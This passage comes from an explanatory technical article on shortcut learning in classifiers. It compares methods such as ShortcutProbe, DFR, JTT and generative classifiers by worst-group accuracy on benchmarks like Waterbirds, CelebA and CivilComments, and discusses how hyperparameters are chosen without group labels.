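It chooses the directions so that the head makes the same prediction from s as from the full embedding, while s stays close to v. In the simplified model, the topic axis would work, because both reviews of soup project to the same point and the head calls that point positive. The method then retrains the head to make this ratio small:

(loss on full embeddings) / (loss on shortcut parts s)

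The ratio is small when the head predicts well from the full embedding but badly from s alone. A head that learned "food means negative" could also have a high loss on s, so a high loss there doesn't always mean that the head ignores the shortcut. This problem is limited because such a rule would also raise the loss on most of the full embeddings.

Zheng and colleagues compared ShortcutProbe with other methods in settings without group labels. They ran DFR with equal numbers of examples from each label instead of each group. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the spurious features are race and gender. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

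| Dataset | ERM | JTT | DFR, labels balanced | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 40.6% | 72.2% | 83.4% |
| CheXpert | 22.0% | 60.4% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| MNLI | 67.0% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| CivilComments | 58.5% | 68.3% | 76.6% | 79.9% |

ShortcutProbe did best on every dataset, but DFR with balanced labels achieved most of the same gain over ERM without looking for shortcuts. ShortcutProbe was far ahead only on CelebA. In a test on CheXpert, using randomly chosen directions also worked better than using none, so some of the remaining gain may not depend on finding a real shortcut.

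The held-out data probably matter more. When Zheng and colleagues used training images to find shortcuts in Waterbirds, the method hardly improved on ERM, because the network already classified most of those images correctly. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that methods in this field usually rely on validation data in which minority groups are well represented. If the held-out images include many waterbirds on land, a new head can learn from them even if nobody has labelled the backgrounds. If a shop set aside a random part of its 200 reviews, both parts would have the same skew.

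### Modelling the whole input

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, change what the model has to learn. An ordinary classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of a label given an input. A generative classifier estimates p(x | y), the probability of the whole input given each label, and picks the label with the highest value of:

p(x | y) · p(y)

For text, they trained a small language model on comments, each preceded by a marker for its correct label. To classify a new comment, they computed the probability of the whole comment after each marker and compared the results. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures.

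Once an ordinary classifier can confidently predict a review's correct label from its topic, it learns little more from that review. A generative classifier still has to predict the remaining words, including those that express an opinion.

That doesn't remove the advantage of using the topic. By Bayes' rule, a perfect generative classifier would compute the same probabilities as a perfect ordinary one, so in the 200 reviews both would still rely on the topic rather than the 85% cue. The generative approach can help when the core feature is more reliable than the shortcut but ordinary training underuses it.

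A simulation by Li and colleagues supports this reading. The shortcut predicted the correct label 90% of the time, and the core feature was nearly free of noise. A simple generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after only 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When the researchers made the core feature noisier, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data.

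They also compared the methods on real datasets, choosing settings without group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Labels balanced | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 31.6% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 42.1% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 55.6% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because Li and colleagues trained every classifier from scratch. The generative classifier's 79.4% on Waterbirds is a large improvement over ERM here, but it is well below the 92.9% that DFR reached with a pretrained network and group labels. On CivilComments, accuracy on ordinary test data fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

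The most controlled comparison used the same architecture and number of parameters for both kinds of classifier on CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% with the ordinary objective and 61.4% with the generative one. This is good evidence that, as Puli and colleagues argued, the training objective can affect reliance on a shortcut when the data stay the same, but the comparison didn't test clusters from pretraining.

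The image models also need a lot of computation. Each took about three days to train on one graphics processor, and classifying a Waterbirds image meant testing 100 noise samples for each of the two labels. Li and colleagues call the amount of computation needed for classification impractically high at present, especially for the diffusion models.

### Choosing the settings

JTT doesn't need group labels for its training data, but its user has to choose how long to train the first classifier and how many times to repeat the training examples it misclassifies. Liu and colleagues chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. They also tried using average accuracy.

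| Method and dataset | Settings chosen by average accuracy | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | 62.5% | 86.7% |
| JTT, CelebA | 40.6% | 81.1% |
| Learning from Failure, Waterbirds | 44.1% | 78.0% |
| Learning from Failure, CelebA | 24.4% | 77.2% |

Both result columns show worst-group accuracy on test data. Learning from Failure, an earlier method, also uses one model's errors to decide which examples to emphasize when training a second model. When settings were chosen without group labels, neither method reached the 72.6% and 47.2% that ERM had achieved with settings chosen using group labels.

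Knowing which groups to label is a bigger difficulty than labelling enough examples. JTT still reached 86.9% with only 119 labelled validation images from Waterbirds, but a developer can't easily choose the groups when the shortcut is a cluster nobody has named.

Zheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues compared methods without using group labels to choose settings, but both teams were promoting rival methods. In both comparisons, JTT did worse than ERM on CelebA. On Waterbirds, JTT gained 6.4 points in one comparison and 0.7 in the other. Pretraining may account for some of the difference.

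The JTT scores that Zheng and colleagues report on Waterbirds, 86.7% in the worst group and 93.3% on average, are identical to those that Liu and colleagues got by choosing settings with group labels. But the worst-group score that Zheng and colleagues report on CelebA, 40.6%, is identical to the one that Liu and colleagues got without group labels. These matches may be a coincidence, but they make the comparison with JTT less reliable.

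The more independent evidence supports using simple methods and being cautious about general claims. *Change is Hard* found that a remedy's success depended on the type of shift. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites earlier work in which discarding examples from large classes, or sampling every class equally often, improved worst-group accuracy. The two later comparisons found the same for CelebA, where blond people are a minority.

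Balancing the labels can't help with the 200 reviews, which already include 100 with each label. Choosing settings by worst-class accuracy, as Zheng and colleagues did, wouldn't reveal the shortcut either. On validation data with the same skew, the cluster rule gets 90% of the reviews in each class right and the 85% cue gets 85%, so this criterion would select the cluster rule. A developer could instead cluster the validation reviews within each label, as GEORGE does with training data, and choose the settings with the highest accuracy in the worst cluster. That would favour the cue, provided the clusters separate the topics and the validation data contain enough exceptions to measure accuracy on them.
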